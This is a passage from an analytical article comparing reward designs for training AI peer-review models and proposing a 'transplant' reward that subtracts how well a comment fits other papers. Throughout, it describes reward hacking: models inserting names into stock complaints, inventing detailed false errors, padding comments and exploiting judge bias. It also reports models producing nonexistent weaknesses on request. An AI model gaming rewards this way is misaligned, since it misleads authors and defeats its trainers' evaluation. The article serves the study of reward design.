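In 2026, several groups rewarded reviewers more directly for engaging with the paper. Taechoyotin and Acuna (2026), in *REM-CTX*, gave their model two extra texts about each paper: descriptions of its figures, and an assessment of its novelty based on a search for similar work. A classifier picks out the review sentences that discuss one of these texts and decides which of them agree with it. The *correspondence reward* for that text is

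$$\text{Corresp}=\frac{\text{sentences that discuss the text and agree with it}}{\text{sentences that discuss the text}}$$

or zero if no sentence discusses it. The total reward adds both correspondence rewards to a quality score from 0 to 9 and a reward for format. A single accurate sentence about a figure earns the full point, and it needn't contain any criticism.

To isolate the two rewards, Taechoyotin and Acuna compared four variants:

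| Correspondence rewards | Score for figures | Score for novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Figures only | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Novelty only | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Neither | 0.54 | 0.58 |

The paper concludes that each reward achieves its aim, but the novelty score was highest with neither reward, and the novelty reward alone raised the figure score more than the figure reward alone did. It is also unclear what the variants were, because the paper describes them as separately trained models and then says that the comparison only removed the extra texts from the input. Criticism was the only part of the quality score that fell during training, perhaps because agreeing with a description is an easier way to earn reward than finding a fault.

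*ProReviewer* uses a grounding score. Its model reads a paper section by section, keeps a log of claims, questions and notes, and must cite log entries for every strength and weakness. Part of the reward comes from a model judge:

$$R_{\text{quality}}=0.5\times\text{technical depth}+0.5\times\text{grounding}$$

The rest rewards valid actions, a complete review and a rating close to the human average. On the researchers' grounding scale, a comment gets full marks if it names a part of the paper and the issue there. The rainfall comment does both, so it would get full marks even though it is false. Şahinuç and colleagues' scale has the same gap.

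No published run removes only the grounding reward, and the nearest comparison changes the reward weights. Doubling the weight of each training phase's main goal (depth and grounding in the second phase) gave a grounding score of 0.64 out of 1, compared with 0.55 with equal weights. Other changes had larger effects. Grounding fell to 0.26 without the log, and a version of ReviewRL that the researchers rebuilt with the same reward functions reached only 0.51. Much of the improvement therefore comes from how the system reads and takes notes.

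The researchers also had two experts check 172 log entries cited in reviews of 30 papers. The experts found that 12.8% misrepresented the paper, often because the model had read a number from the wrong row or column of a table. A comment based on such an entry can look grounded in the paper even though the entry is wrong.

*ActReview* comes closest to rewarding specificity as such. Its model receives a paper and a type of weakness, such as missing theoretical justification, and writes criticisms of that type and suggestions for fixing them. For each pairing of paper and weakness, GPT-5.4 writes a separate rubric, after seeing several of the model's own attempts and two reference answers. An answer that breaks one of the rubric's hard rules, for instance by inventing content, earns nothing. Any other answer earns

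$$R=\sum_i w_i s_i$$

where $s_i$ is its score on requirement $i$, from 0 to 1, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

One published rubric for a paper on point clouds (sets of points that describe a shape) rewards noticing that the paper assesses a synthetic experiment without any numerical measure. It penalises stock complaints about baselines that have no support in the paper. A generic rubric for the same task rewards saying that more experiments would strengthen the paper, so the datasets comment would score well under it.

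The researchers compared four kinds of training, with GPT-5.4 as the judge:

| Training | Criticisms, overall | Suggestions, actionability | Suggestions, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 59.4 | 65.2 | 62.8 |
| Reward from one fixed rubric | 60.7 | 64.1 | 61.0 |
| Reward from a judge without a rubric | 65.1 | 72.4 | 68.7 |
| Reward from a rubric for each paper and weakness | 69.3 | 77.6 | 73.4 |

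The fixed rubric helped little or not at all, even though it assigned a very low score to generic advice. Apparently a judge needs a description of what a specific answer would look like for each paper. But GPT-5.4 wrote the rubrics, applied them during training and graded the results, which probably favours the bottom row.

The table also has no column for specificity. The text lists specificity as an improvement, but a separate automatic specificity score fell from 0.96 after imitation to 0.57 after training with the individual rubrics. Part of the fall may be because the model made fewer criticisms per request (1.24, down from 1.74).

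### Other papers as negative examples

None of these systems, and apparently no other published reviewer, is trained by showing that a comment also fits other papers. Those that use other papers treat them as background, as in Taechoyotin and Acuna's novelty search. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets its model search an index of 593,092 computer science papers and checks the model's citations against the record of its searches. It also rewards similarity to an expert's review of the same paper, and avoids model judges because their verdicts are inconsistent. A generic complaint would still receive part of this reward, but subtracting the complaint's similarity to expert reviews of other papers would remove much of that part.

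*ActReview* includes a related test, which asks the trained model for weaknesses that the paper doesn't have, using 360 mismatched pairs of paper and weakness. The model correctly declined 78.3% of the time, but produced the requested complaint for the other fifth or so. It still answered 95.4% of requests about real weaknesses. The training data contained no mismatched pairs, though it would be easy to add some and reward the model for declining.

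Outside peer review, *UpSkill* (2026) trains a language model to follow numbered "skills" that should each lead to a different kind of answer. The reward compares the probability of each token under the chosen skill with its average probability under all the skills:

$$\sum_t\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,z,y_{<t})}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{z'}p(y_t\mid x,z',y_{<t})}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $z$ is the chosen skill, $N$ is the number of skills, and $y_t$ is a token that follows the tokens $y_{<t}$. With papers in place of skills, this would reward comments that are much more likely for their own paper than for others. It would also reward copying. With five papers in the average, each token could add at most ln 5, or about 1.6, and a copied name that occurs in only one of the papers would add nearly that much.

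### A transplant reward

The transplant test suggests a simpler reward. The following version is a construction for illustration:

$$r(c)=\text{fit}(c,p)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{fit}(c,q_i)$$

Here $c$ is a comment, $p$ is the paper it was written about, $q_1$ to $q_k$ are other papers, and fit is 1 if a judge decides the comment fits a given paper and 0 if not. Multi-task peer prediction uses the same kind of subtraction to set raters' payments.

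The subtraction in the transplant reward works only because the second term depends on the comment. *MaxIM* (2026), which trains models to write summaries, also subtracts a baseline, which is how well a predictor does without the summary. This adjusts for how hard each text is, but the baseline is the same for every summary of a text, so it doesn't change which summary scores highest. The transplant reward subtracts more from a stock comment than from a specific one.

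The table shows scores for the four comments on the flood paper, tested against four machine learning papers on other topics with three kinds of judge. In the first column, the judge reads only abstracts and decides whether the comment would make sense for each paper. The second column adds a check of the comment against the full flood paper, and a false comment scores zero. In the third, the judge reads all five papers in full, sees the comment with identifying names removed, and says it fits a paper only if it is true of that paper.

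| Comment | Abstracts only | Abstracts, plus a check of the flood paper | Full papers, names removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets comment | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |
| Velm comment | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Rainfall comment | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Basin40 comment | 1 − 0 = 1 | 1 | 1 − 0.75 = 0.25 |

The simplest version removes all credit from the datasets comment, which would make sense for any of the five papers. But it gives the false rainfall comment and a stock complaint with "Basin40" in it as much credit as the Velm comment. A model trained on this reward would soon learn to add names to stock complaints and to invent detailed errors. Removing names makes the first trick harder, and checking the flood paper stops the second. In the last column, the two stock comments keep some credit because one of the four other papers doesn't share the fault.

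*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows how much checking criticisms against the paper under review can matter. A small model was rewarded for criticisms that rest on correct premises and threaten one of the paper's main claims, and for covering a list of good reference criticisms. With the full reward, 47.4% of its criticisms were both correct and substantial, and it covered 51.4% of the reference list. Without the reward for correct premises, it still covered 53.0% of the list, but only 13.1% of its criticisms were both correct and substantial, so the known problems it found were mixed in with mostly bad criticisms.

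The checker's scores had a correlation of only 0.41 with those of GPT-5.4, which had supplied its training examples. Using an untrained checker, whose correlation was close to zero, cut the share of good criticisms to 20.4%.

Some false criticisms remained even with the better checker. One called for a correction to a formula in Definition 4.1, but the proposed correction was identical to the original formula. Complaints about inconsistent notation rose from 0.3% to 9.5% of the model's criticisms during reinforcement learning, and they were correct less often than its other criticisms. A transplant reward without a correctness check would give full credit to a complaint like the one about Definition 4.1, because no other paper has that definition.

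Removing names doesn't prevent every kind of padding, either. A reviewer could write, "Since the network uses rainfall from the seven days before the forecast, it is unclear how sensitive the results are to hyperparameters." The description of the network is accurate and fits few other papers, but the complaint is still generic. Reducing each comment to a bare complaint, as in GEM, would remove the padding, but also much of what makes the Velm comment specific.

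A model could also concentrate on trivia, since a comment about a wrong unit on one axis of Figure 3 gets the same reward as the Velm comment. Rewarding importance, as Ryu and colleagues do, would reduce this incentive.

### Rewarding rare comments

An inverse-frequency reward, such as one based on ITF-IDF, takes less compute because it needs no judge, but it is easier to game. A model could word each request for more datasets so oddly that it no longer counts as a repeat, which would only make the same advice harder to read. The model could also use each of its stock complaints on only one paper in 20.

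Penalising common phrases can also discourage good comments. In the experiment by Ryu and colleagues, none of the model's criticisms contained "can you" after the imitation stage, but 71.9% did after reinforcement learning. An inverse-frequency reward might discourage this habit, especially if it counted phrases. But criticisms with the phrase were correct more often than those without it, by 15.5 percentage points. One made a specific request, asking the authors for quantitative evidence about where certain examples lay in their model's internal representation.

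### Extra judge calls and common faults

A transplant reward requires many more calls to the judge. Ryu and colleagues sampled six reviews of each of five papers per training step. At about eight criticisms per review, that gives roughly 240 criticisms to check. Checking each one against its own paper and 12 others would take about 3,100 calls per step. Two passes through their 889 training papers would then take about 1.1 million calls, compared with 85,000 for checking each criticism against its own paper alone. At 15,000 tokens per paper, roughly the average in the ICLR collection used for *ProReviewer*, the judge would have to read nearly 17 billion tokens over those 1.1 million calls.

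Using two other papers, with a new random pair each time, would cut this to about 260,000 calls. The rewards would be noisier, since a complaint that fits half of all papers would fit neither of the two a quarter of the time. This noise should partly average out over training. Bias in the judge is harder to fix, because over thousands of attempts the model can learn to produce whatever the judge tends to score highly, including polished wording.

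Even with a perfect judge, a reviewer would get no credit for identifying a fault that all the compared papers share. If every medical study in the comparison lacked a control group, a reviewer who pointed this out would earn 1 − 1 = 0, the same as for saying nothing.

A gentler version would pay for correctness first and deduct only part of the fit to other papers:

$$r(c)=\text{fit}(c,p)\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{fit}(c,q_i)\right)$$

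With $\lambda$ = 0.5 and the judge from the last column of the table, the Velm comment earns 1, the datasets comment about 0.63, the remark about control groups 0.5 and the rainfall comment 0. Adding up the rewards for separate comments, though, would let a model earn half a point for every common fault it lists. Averaging them prevents that but again penalizes the remark about control groups, since adding it to a review that contains only the Velm comment would lower the average from 1 to 0.75. A limit on the number of comments would work better, because the model could then include a common fault whenever it had nothing more specific to say.
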